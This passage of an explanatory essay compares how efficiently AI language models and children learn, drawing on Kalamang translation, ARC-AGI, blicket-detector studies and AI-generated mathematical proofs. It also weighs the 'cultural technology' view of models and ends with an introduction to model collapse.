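School subjects may be different, but none of these experiments tested them. Children can learn greetings by overhearing them, but hardly anyone learns long division that way. Teachers and textbook writers have worked out over generations which examples to show and in what order, so a lesson may come much closer to the two well-chosen shades than everyday talk does. Li and colleagues gave their models the content of primary-school lessons, but not a teacher who could notice a misunderstanding and choose the next example to correct it.

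## How quickly a trained model learns something new

A child who starts long division already speaks a language, can count and has had years of lessons. A model that has finished pretraining also has earlier learning to build on. The ratio of trillions of words for a model to millions for a child describes a model that started with random weights, so it doesn't show how quickly a trained model learns something new.

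A trained model can learn something new in two ways. Developers can train it further, which permanently changes its weights and is usually called fine-tuning. Or a user can put examples or instructions in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. This works because every token the model predicts depends on everything in the prompt, so an example on the first page can affect an answer much later. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

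### Kalamang from one book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua that barely appears online, so a model probably didn't learn it during pretraining. But a linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues turned that book into a test. A model gets the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and has to translate sentences it hasn't seen. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many short sequences of letters the translation shares with a correct one.

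*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for translating from English into Kalamang. The best of the first models scored 45.8, and a linguist who learned from the same materials scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later scored 59.1.

The model led the linguist by two points on this measure, but it's safer to say that the two did about equally well. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) notes that the test has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the linguist may have learned from the test sentences. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes the same research as showing that models fell short of the human.

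The grammar has about 100,000 words, roughly what Frank's typical child hears in five or six days. No child can translate anything after a week of listening, but the model had already been trained on English and on a lot of writing about grammar. The linguist also started with knowledge of English and grammar, so an adult is the right comparison here.

Aycock and colleagues also separated the book's example sentences from its explanations. On a similar scale that also counts matching words, a smaller Gemini model scored 11.0 without the book, 22.6 with only the explanations, 33.7 with only the examples and their word-by-word glosses, and 34.4 with the whole book. The explanations make up about four fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples raised the score by only 0.7 points. So the model learned Kalamang mainly from examples of its use, as a child would, although children don't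 get a translation with every sentence.

*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same grammar books. The books describe Kalamang, Tuatschin (a Romansh dialect from Switzerland) and Mandan (a critically endangered Native American language). The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for translating into English. These scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier studies because the test sentences differ.

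| What the model received | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Sections of the grammar in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the book's example sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on new sentences generated from the book (best of 32 versions) | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

For Kalamang, putting the book in the prompt more than doubled the translation score, while fine-tuning on its sentences barely helped. For Tuatschin, fine-tuning worked better, probably because the model had already seen related dialects. Mandan packs a lot of grammar into long words, and the model translated it badly whatever material it received. The comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning, since the researchers trained only a tiny set of added weights, for three passes over the sentences.

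Problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad test learning from far less material than a book. Contestants, who are secondary school students, get a small set of words or sentences from a language they have probably never seen and must work out its rules. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, gave models the unpublished problems from the 2026 contest, and members of the official jury marked the answers by the criteria used for students. Claude Opus 4.8 scored high enough for a gold medal. Some models may have known a little about the languages beforehand, but this did not help them much. Earlier studies consistently found that even the best models did poorly at such problems. Small models still do poorly, and the two that the jury marked scored in the range of the bottom 5 percent of contestants.

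### Puzzles that need few examples

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how well a system learns from very little. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in this year's competition solved 91.25 percent of the hidden puzzles in the second version, compared with 24.03 percent for last year's winner.

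The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The games rely only on basic notions such as objects, so people can't use what they know about keys and ladders, as they could in Dubey's platform game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9 percent, and it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent.

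These scores depend heavily on what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the first and 98.6 percent in the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up.

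Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the near-perfect score to this surrounding software. But the software only let the model remember what it had already worked out, which human players do anyway, and didn't contain the rules of the games. A more serious doubt is that a high score may partly reflect long experience with this kind of puzzle, since developers can train models on the public puzzles and on any number of imitations.

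Even a network that starts from scratch can do fairly well in such a narrow area. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from random weights on about 1,000 puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not their answers. After an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, it solved 44 percent of the public test puzzles in the first version, but only 7 percent in the second. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, also starts with no knowledge of its games. It beat the standard human score on more than half of a set of Atari games after about two hours' worth of play on each, partly by rehearsing moves in a model of the game that it had learned. Neither system had read any text. So networks aren't slow to learn in every area, but neither of these had to learn anything as broad as a language.

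### The same sentences for people and models

Laboratory studies can give people and models the same thing to learn. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) used an invented ranking of five famous Americans by how well they played chess. Learners marked eight statements true or false, each comparing two neighbours in the ranking, such as "Einstein is better at chess than Lincoln". They saw the statements repeatedly in shuffled order and were given the correct answer after each attempt.

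People needed ten repetitions on average to get more than 90 percent right. Three fine-tuned models, with about 70 billion parameters each, needed 35. When the same models had the earlier statements and answers in the prompt, they needed two.

The gap between 10 and 35 is a factor of 3.5, far smaller than the factor of thousands in the data gap. A better choice of learning rate and other settings might have narrowed it. By this measure, a pretrained model doesn't learn dramatically more slowly than a person, even when it has to store new facts in its weights.

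Human learners and models differed much more in what they could do with the facts. The test included reversed statements, such as "Lincoln is worse at chess than Einstein", and comparisons between people who weren't next to each other in the ranking. Human learners got about 88 percent of all the test statements right, and the fine-tuned models got about 76 percent. The models remembered the original statements perfectly but did no better than chance on the reversed ones, although anyone who understands that Einstein is better at chess than Lincoln also knows that Lincoln is worse than Einstein.

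Han and McClelland excluded the 18 of 72 participants who hadn't learned the original statements well enough, which makes people look slightly better in the comparison. But the exclusion can't explain why models that learned the statements perfectly failed on the reversals.

Many of the successful participants had turned the separate statements into a single ranked list in their heads. They were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who hadn't, and also faster. When Han and McClelland put the list in the prompt, one of the models answered almost perfectly. They concluded that models can use such a summary but don't create one unprompted. That was a fair description of the models they tested, which date from 2024, but by September 2026 Astra was writing down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and using them to plan its moves.

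Other research suggests that models store facts in their weights inefficiently. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies. The models could store roughly 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about half as much when it appeared 100 times. Most people need fewer than 100 readings to learn a birthday. However, the study measured how much a full network can hold, so a model with spare capacity may also need far fewer repetitions to learn a single fact.

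In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, using the same invented facts for both. Models generally drew more of the right conclusions, including reversals, when the facts were in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers first had a model draw conclusions from the facts in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the training text. So fine-tuning is weaker partly because the model doesn't work out what a new fact implies before storing it, whereas people often do.

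### Why each new skill takes so much practice

Developers pay a great deal to teach trained models, which is puzzling if those models can learn from a single book. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year supplying expert examples. One firm might advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and another for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. By his count, each of these narrow skills takes hundreds of experts, on top of the model's own many attempts at each task.

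A simple calculation shows why reinforcement learning needs both the attempts and the experts. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, a thousand attempts have only a 0.1 percent chance of producing a success. In the common method that Patel mentions, called GRPO, training then changes nothing, because it compares each attempt with the others in its group:

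A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's score, μ is the group's average score and σ is the spread of the scores. A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did. If every attempt fails, each r equals μ and the model has nothing to learn from. Expert examples help by making success more likely from the start. If they raise p to 1 percent, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of including at least one success.

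Even then, the model learns little from each attempt. A pass or fail provides at most 1 bit of information, and when only 1 percent of attempts succeed, the average is 0.08 bits. A thousand attempts provide about 80 bits, as much as 27 tokens of text at 3 bits each. A student who gets a problem wrong can learn far more by looking at the worked solution or asking a teacher which step was the mistake. Much of the inefficiency Patel describes therefore comes from pass-or-fail feedback, and a person who heard only "right" or "wrong" after a long piece of work would also learn slowly.

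Patel also gives driving as an example. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training, he says, the total is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. But these companies want cars that crash far less often than new drivers do, so the comparison is between different levels of skill. Their networks also have to be small enough to run on a car's computer, and smaller networks learn less from each example.

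The essay *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's figure but argues that it measures "the wrong loop". On this view, training is a slow outer loop that builds a learner, and the finished model uses a fast inner loop when it works on a new problem. Pretraining then corresponds to evolution and childhood combined, and a child who learns a board game in an afternoon should be compared with a model that reads the rules in its prompt.

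The results on Kalamang, the linguistics problems and ARC-AGI all support this reply, because in each case a model learned something new about as well as capable people did, from about as little material. Patel could answer that if in-context learning were good enough, developers would put a manual in the prompt and save the billions they spend on expert examples. But that spending shows only that developers find the examples worth buying. A company that sells a model to millions of users wants it to format a document correctly every time, without a long prompt, and may pay for a thousand examples even if twenty would teach the basics.

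Even if the reply is correct, the model still depends on inherited culture, because it learned how to learn from a prompt by training on the cultural record. The linguist also relied on inherited culture, which supplied concepts such as the suffix. Someone who had never been to school could do very little with a 500-page grammar.

### Making the learning last

Unlike a child's learning, in-context learning also doesn't last, because the model loses the information once it leaves the prompt. Han and McClelland's participants had to remember the chess rankings through a break filled with arithmetic problems, whereas the models had every statement in the prompt during the test.

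A prompt also holds much less language than a child hears growing up. Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens, which is less than two months of speech to Frank's typical child. And models often can't make good use of everything that fits. Petty and colleagues gave GPT-5 the complete rules and vocabulary of pairs of invented languages and asked it to translate between them. It was almost perfect with the smallest grammars, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand words and rules that a human language needs. It also did worse on sentences of more than 20 words. Its typical mistakes were using the wrong word from the list, making one up or leaving a word untranslated. An adult English speaker knows about 40,000 words and rarely makes such mistakes.

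The obvious solution is to move what the model has learned into its weights, but training on something new can damage older skills because the same weights store everything else. Learning one thing after another without such losses is called continual learning. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. They trained a small model to translate several rare languages with dictionary entries, sample sentences and, where available, grammar passages in the prompt. Then they tested it on five unrelated languages, again with materials in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations lowered its average score on these five from 18 out of 100 to 9.

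Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for translations close to the correct one, raised the average to 27 instead. The model's score for translating English into Kalamang rose from 26 to 35, although it had never trained on Kalamang. On Romansh varieties included in the training, ordinary fine-tuning did better, scoring 60 points to reinforcement learning's 52. Reinforcement learning gave the model a lasting skill at using a grammar and dictionary, but the model still needed those materials in the prompt for each new language.

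Other methods try to preserve the content itself. In *Cartridges* (2025), a model studies a long text on its own and stores the result in a compact form that it can reload later. This is useful for Kalamang because the grammar's main chapters, the word list and the sample sentences together are too long for the prompt of the study's Llama 3 models. *SIEVE* (2026) breaks a text into small units, such as a grammar rule or a group of word translations, and trains the model on material built from them so that the knowledge ends up in the weights. Both methods resemble what Lampinen's team did, because the model works with the information before storing it.

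Ravikumar and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much of a book's benefit a model keeps when it learns through fine-tuning instead of having the book in its prompt. With sections of the Kalamang grammar in the prompt, the model gained 16.5 points. The best version fine-tuned on sentences generated from the book gained 10.2 points, about 60 percent as much, and no longer needed the book. But that was the best of 32 versions, and the average one gained only about a fifth as much as the model with the book in its prompt. The experiment also used only one book, whereas a child has to add new words to the same memory every day for years while keeping the old ones.

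## Whether models only pass on human knowledge or also add to it

A model that learns to translate Kalamang from a grammar book relies on what a linguist found out and wrote down. The model learns a language that is new to it but adds nothing to what people already knew about that language. Some researchers think this is true of everything language models do. They regard a model as a new way for people to use one another's knowledge, as print once was. They therefore see little sense in comparing it with an individual learner such as a child.

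### Models as cultural technologies

The best-known advocate of this view is Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, she groups language models with writing, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia as "cultural technologies", which let people use information that others have created. According to the Templeton Foundation, she thinks too many stories about AI resemble the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control. She prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers offer to make soup from a stone, and the soup turns out well because they persuade the villagers to add vegetables and meat.

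In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans list what people put into a modern chatbot: the text and pictures in its training data, ratings of its answers by tens of thousands of workers, and users' prompts. A model can rearrange this material, for instance by turning plain prose into flowery metaphor. But on their account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. The model's summary of those applicants' writing also loses detail, much as a price reduces everything that buyers and sellers know about a product to one number.

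Individual people can also act on the world, form ideas about how it works, revise those ideas when the evidence goes against them, and set themselves new goals. A small child does most of this with a new toy. Farrell and colleagues treat imitation and innovation as different abilities, and note that imitation would be pointless if nobody ever came up with anything new. They conclude that large models are not intelligent agents and won't become agents with more data and computing. They allow that some other kind of AI system might, since human brains show that it is possible.

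Farrell and Shalizi add a statistical reason in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Training lowers a model's average error, so it favors accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A model should therefore do worst on unusual situations and "anything genuinely novel".

Shalizi is blunter in his own essay, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He denies that models reason or plan, and compares the fear of superintelligent ones to nightmares about a library's card catalogue running wild. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who held that intelligence belongs to one person and dies with that person, while intellect is what intelligent people have stored up for everyone. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it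 have learned it. Shalizi thinks large models give access to stored intellect but have no creative intelligence of their own.

Much of this is hard to dispute, but models can be built from human knowledge and still add to it. The cultural record contains the material for many results that nobody has worked out. For example, two research papers may together answer a question that neither answers alone, even though nobody has read both. Farrell and colleagues themselves hope that models will reveal connections of this kind. The experiments behind the view mostly address the further claim that models can't add to human knowledge.

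### Choosing an unusual tool

In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik published a test of whether models could find new uses for familiar things. One question was how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works, because its base can be traced.

*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) compared people and language models on two tasks. When asked which object went best with the usual tool, people and GPT-4 did about equally well, at 85 and 83 percent. The gap was wider when they had to choose a substitute for the tool. Children chose the useful object 85.2 percent of the time and adults 95.7 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for GPT-4 and 58.9 percent for GPT-3.5. Guessing would score 33 percent. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik suggested that learning from large amounts of text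 may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, interpret the same scores differently. GPT-4 was 9.3 points behind the children, who were 10.5 points behind the adults, yet nobody took the gap between children and adults as evidence that children can't innovate. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new questions, each with four options, including two that were tempting but useless, and then a harder version with nine options. In some runs, they told the models to evaluate every object before choosing.

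| | Four options | Four options, evaluating each | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 86% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 81% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 52% | 35% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 11% |

GPT-4o did about as well as adults once it evaluated each object. It improved on GPT-3.5 when asked how to carry water without a glass. GPT-3.5's answers sometimes mentioned that a swimming cap keeps water out, but rarely that an upside-down cap would keep water in, and it chose the cap only 10 percent of the time. GPT-4o chose it every time. Both models failed when asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They preferred a peeler, while 80 percent of adults realised that the edge of a ruler would work. Perhaps a person needs experience handling such objects to know this.

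GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this gap had nearly closed long before the models of 2026. The test was also modest, because the right answer is on the list and plenty of text mentions that swimming caps are waterproof. A model that succeeds has combined recorded facts in a way it has probably never read, which is more than imitation, but it hasn't discovered anything people didn't already know.

### Finding out how a machine works

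Gopnik's other main test uses a machine whose workings the learner can't look up. She and David Sobel introduced it in 2000 as the "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Some machines turn on with any one blicket, while others require more than one at the same time. The learner must work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

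Young children are good at this, sometimes better than adults. In a 2014 study by Christopher Lucas and colleagues, preschoolers readily accepted that a machine needed several objects together when the evidence supported this, while adults tended to assume that a single object was enough. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children aged four to six explored a machine freely and took about 12 actions on average, whether the machine needed several objects or only one.

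Early AI systems did badly on the blicket task. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, gave reinforcement-learning programs up to 3 million steps of practice on a simplified version. The programs learned the machines they trained on but could not work out the ones the researchers had held back. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that Google's language model LaMDA scored about 3.4 on the simplest question about gears that push each other, but only around 1 on the blicket questions. Unlike blickets, gears are a subject people have written a great deal about. GX-Chen and six co-authors (2025) found that newer language models reliably recognised machines that any one object could start but struggled with the other kind, much as adults had.

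Machines that need several objects at once are harder for any learner to work out. Suppose there are four objects, at least one of them a blicket. Trying each alone takes four tests. If any one blicket is enough to turn the machine on, these tests identify all the blickets. If the machine needs two or more together, every test fails, and 11 possible sets remain: six pairs, four groups of three, and all four. The learner then needs a different approach, such as putting on everything except one object. The machine stays off exactly when the missing object is a blicket, so four more tests identify all the blickets.

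In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues let adults and language models choose their own tests on a machine like this, where two of the four objects were blickets. The table shows how often the adults and models identified both the blickets and the rule.

| | Any one is enough | Both needed | Tests used in successful attempts, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) | 11.2 |
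| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on the harder machine. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that it remained below the "top" human participants, but they defined that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it on accuracy. The top group did use fewer tests, 8.5 on average. However, the 24 attempts covered only six different puzzles, each repeated four times. GPT-5's training data may also have included papers about blickets. The researchers renamed them "nexioms" to make the task look unfamiliar, but a model trained on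 twenty years of papers about such machines may still guess that the rule requires two objects. A four-year-old has no such hint, and this study did not test children.

The same experiment supports the idea that people learn by testing things for themselves. A second group of adults saw the same evidence by watching a recording of somebody else's tests. With the harder rule, 45 percent of them identified the right objects, compared with 69 percent of those who had chosen the tests. The models did not consistently do better when they chose their own tests.

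Another study, *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), changed the rule partway through. It paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two kinds of software. One led the model through stages of exploring, combining objects, evaluating and checking. The other detected when a working rule stopped working and told the model that the rule appeared to have changed. Over 1,085 trials, the stages accounted for 94 percent of the gain in accuracy, while the warnings kept the model from settling too early on the old rule. Farrell and colleagues could fairly point out that people had supplied the crucial idea. But Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the controls and goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions.

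Within about four years, models went from failing these tests to matching adults on some of them. The early scores are good evidence about the models of the time, but they didn't mark a permanent limit. They are weak evidence about data efficiency, because the tests measure what a trained model can discover rather than how much text it needed to learn from first.

### Human knowledge and the bitter lesson

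The computer scientist Anna Rogers has a different argument for the importance of the record, which doesn't depend on models failing any test. It concerns "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that methods that exploit large amounts of computation keep beating methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. People often treat language models as the best example.

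Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, thinks language models may show the opposite of Sutton's bitter lesson, which is that general methods using more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. Developers stopped writing grammar rules by hand but replaced them with far larger amounts of text written by other people, so scaling up increased the dependence on human knowledge. In chess and Go, Sutton's leading examples, a program can generate unlimited games by playing itself, but nobody can generate true statements about the world that way. In slides from March 2026, Rogers says that text written by a model can teach another model the form of a summary, but the facts in it still have to come from people.

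Sutton partly agrees. In a 2025 interview that Rogers quotes, he called language models both a way of using massive computation and "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether systems that learn from their own experience would overtake language models.

Rogers's argument about where knowledge of the world comes from is convincing. A model also can't learn who won yesterday's election just by training on more text. But she limits her claim to subjects in which human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn, as opposed to physics or abstract logic alone. Mathematics mostly falls outside that claim. People have to supply the definitions and a good deal of technique, but whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. Proving theorems is also more like playing chess than writing an encyclopedia, because a model can produce unlimited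 attempts and a program can check them.

### Proofs that were not in the record

In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Shalizi wrote that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things that no individual mind could. He had no idea what the equivalent might be for large models, but thought we might find out.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid of points with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Carefully chosen spacing gives more, and Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, no arrangement could do substantially better than such a grid. The model showed that some arrangements can. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

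This case is hard to reconcile with the view that a model can only summarise. The disproof wasn't in the record, and anyone faithfully summarising what mathematicians had written about the problem would have said that the conjecture was probably true.

Larger results followed. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each formula combines about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps of arithmetic at that size. The permanent looks simpler because it has no minus signs, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut. The proofs establish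 that none exists, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Scott Aaronson notes in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was also proved in November, using AI. It implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a given number is never off by much more than that number's square root. There are 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

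Two other results from 2026 make it harder for a defender of the cultural-technology view to argue that these proofs are clever recombinations of existing techniques, or that a computer with enough power simply tried everything. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports on OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Somebody using the AI model Fable also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was very unlikely to have been found by brute force.

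These cannot be memorised answers either, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorise. Rogers is suspicious of high scores on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, because OpenAI had privileged access to it. That is a reasonable worry about a test whose answers have already been written down.

Shalizi's claim that models don't reason has therefore become hard to defend in any form that matters. He could maintain that a model only samples likely text, and that the reasoning is in the text, not the model. But if sampling can produce a long, valid and original proof, we can no longer use that description to predict what a model will fail to do. The statistical argument about novelty is similarly weak, because it applies to a system trained only to match existing text, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results however unusual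 they are. In another footnote, Shalizi mentions that developers can deliberately train a model away from the distribution of its source text, and he thinks the possibilities are huge.

The proofs are still consistent with much of the view. They use concepts, notation and earlier theorems that people developed over centuries, so they are no evidence that a model could do mathematics without the record. People also chose the problems and decided they were important, so the proofs don't show that models can set new goals, an ability that Farrell and colleagues count as part of being an agent.

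Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a learner that can't experiment on the world, because a proof can be checked without building anything or waiting for a patient to recover. In most subjects, an idea that looks right may fail for reasons that nobody has recorded, and a scientist finds out only by trying it. Even in AI research, where the experiments run on computers, models were far behind people at inventing a training method in Epoch AI's October 2026 test. Success at proving theorems is therefore a poor guide to how soon models will make discoveries in fields such as medicine or farming.

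### Solving a problem and understanding it

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, expressed a different reservation. They declared that AI companies are harming the subject by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want.

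When people did all the work, solving a problem and understanding it usually went together. Someone who spends ten years on a problem builds up methods and examples, teaches them to students, and can explain afterwards why the obvious approaches fail, so the solution is evidence that this has happened. A model can produce a proof without any of this, and the proof assistant Lean can confirm that every step is correct even if no one can say why the theorem is true.

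But a proof adds to knowledge even before anybody understands it well. Mathematicians had published many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof in November removed that assumption from all of them. Understanding can also come later. In an account of the Jacobian counterexample, Tao studies what a model found and tries to explain it to other people. This reverses the direction in which knowledge is supposed to flow on the cultural-technology view.

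The medallists' complaint is about what is good for mathematics, and is not an argument that models add nothing. It suggests that a result becomes fully part of the culture only when people can teach it and build on it, and for now much of that work falls to people.

### Holding people to the same standard

Gopnik still contrasts children with machines. Two months after the unit distance result, Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review published her *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), which retells the stories of the golem and the stone soup and adds one about a digital child.

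Part of the disagreement arises because "discovery" can mean finding something new to the finder or something new to everyone. A four-year-old who works out the blicket machine makes the first kind of discovery, since the experimenter already knew how it worked. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture made the second kind. Children are remarkably good at the first and hardly ever achieve the second, so the fact that they have never settled a conjecture is no criticism of them. Likewise, a preschooler's need for fewer examples to understand a toy is a poor reason to say that a model that has settled a conjecture can't innovate.

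Dependence on the human record can't decide whether models add to knowledge either, because people depend on that record too. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he relied on decades of work on elliptic curves and on a result by Kenneth Ribet that connected them to the theorem. His proof still added to what mathematicians knew. If we credit people with what they add to the knowledge they inherit, we have to credit models in the same way.

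A model can still add new knowledge even if it is a weak individual learner that owes nearly all its abilities to a very large inheritance. In arguments about the data gap, it is easy to confuse depending on inherited knowledge with being unable to add to it. The amount a model inherited affects how difficult it is to reach the point where it can contribute, and perhaps which subjects it can contribute to.

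Barzun's distinction suggests a more demanding test, which is whether models could rebuild the common stock of intellect if it were destroyed. He thought only intelligent individuals could do this. People evidently built it once, but no single mathematician could rebuild it alone. A fair test would therefore examine what a whole population of models could build from one another's work.

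## What happens when models learn from other models

Every language model in the experiments below had trained on human text before it learned from another model. The experiments therefore test what happens to inherited human knowledge when models pass it on to one another, not whether models could rebuild that knowledge from nothing. In some experiments the knowledge decayed within ten generations, while in others later models could do things that no single model had managed alone.

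### The ratchet

In 1999 the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. For example, somebody improves a fishing net, others copy the improvement accurately enough that it outlives the inventor, and the next inventor starts from the better net.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated society of language models, takes three of the usual criteria for cumulative culture from research on people. Learners have to copy accurately, keep the changes that help, and refine or combine what they have kept. Accurate copying alone is not enough, since a recipe photocopied for a century would not improve.

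Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, set a stricter test, in which the last generation has to outperform a single learner that practised for as many steps as all the generations combined. Researchers can make this comparison with people in a short laboratory game, but not for a culture that took centuries to build, because nobody lives that long. They usually compare such a culture with what one person could work out in a lifetime.

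### Copies of copies

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model output. The simplest example is a normal distribution, or bell curve, fitted to the heights of n people. Its mean is the average height, and its variance is the average squared distance of the heights from that mean. We then draw n new heights from the curve, discard the old ones, fit a new curve to the new heights, and repeat.

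Suppose the current curve has variance v. The new heights lie at an average squared distance of v from the curve's mean. But the next fit measures distances from the new heights' own average, which misses the curve's mean by v/n (again squared, and on average). The next curve's variance is therefore, on average,

v − v/n = (1 − 1/n) · v

With 100 heights, each round removes 1 percent of the remaining variance. About 37 percent is left after 100 rounds, and less than 1 percent after 500. By then everyone is nearly the same height, although no step favoured uniformity.

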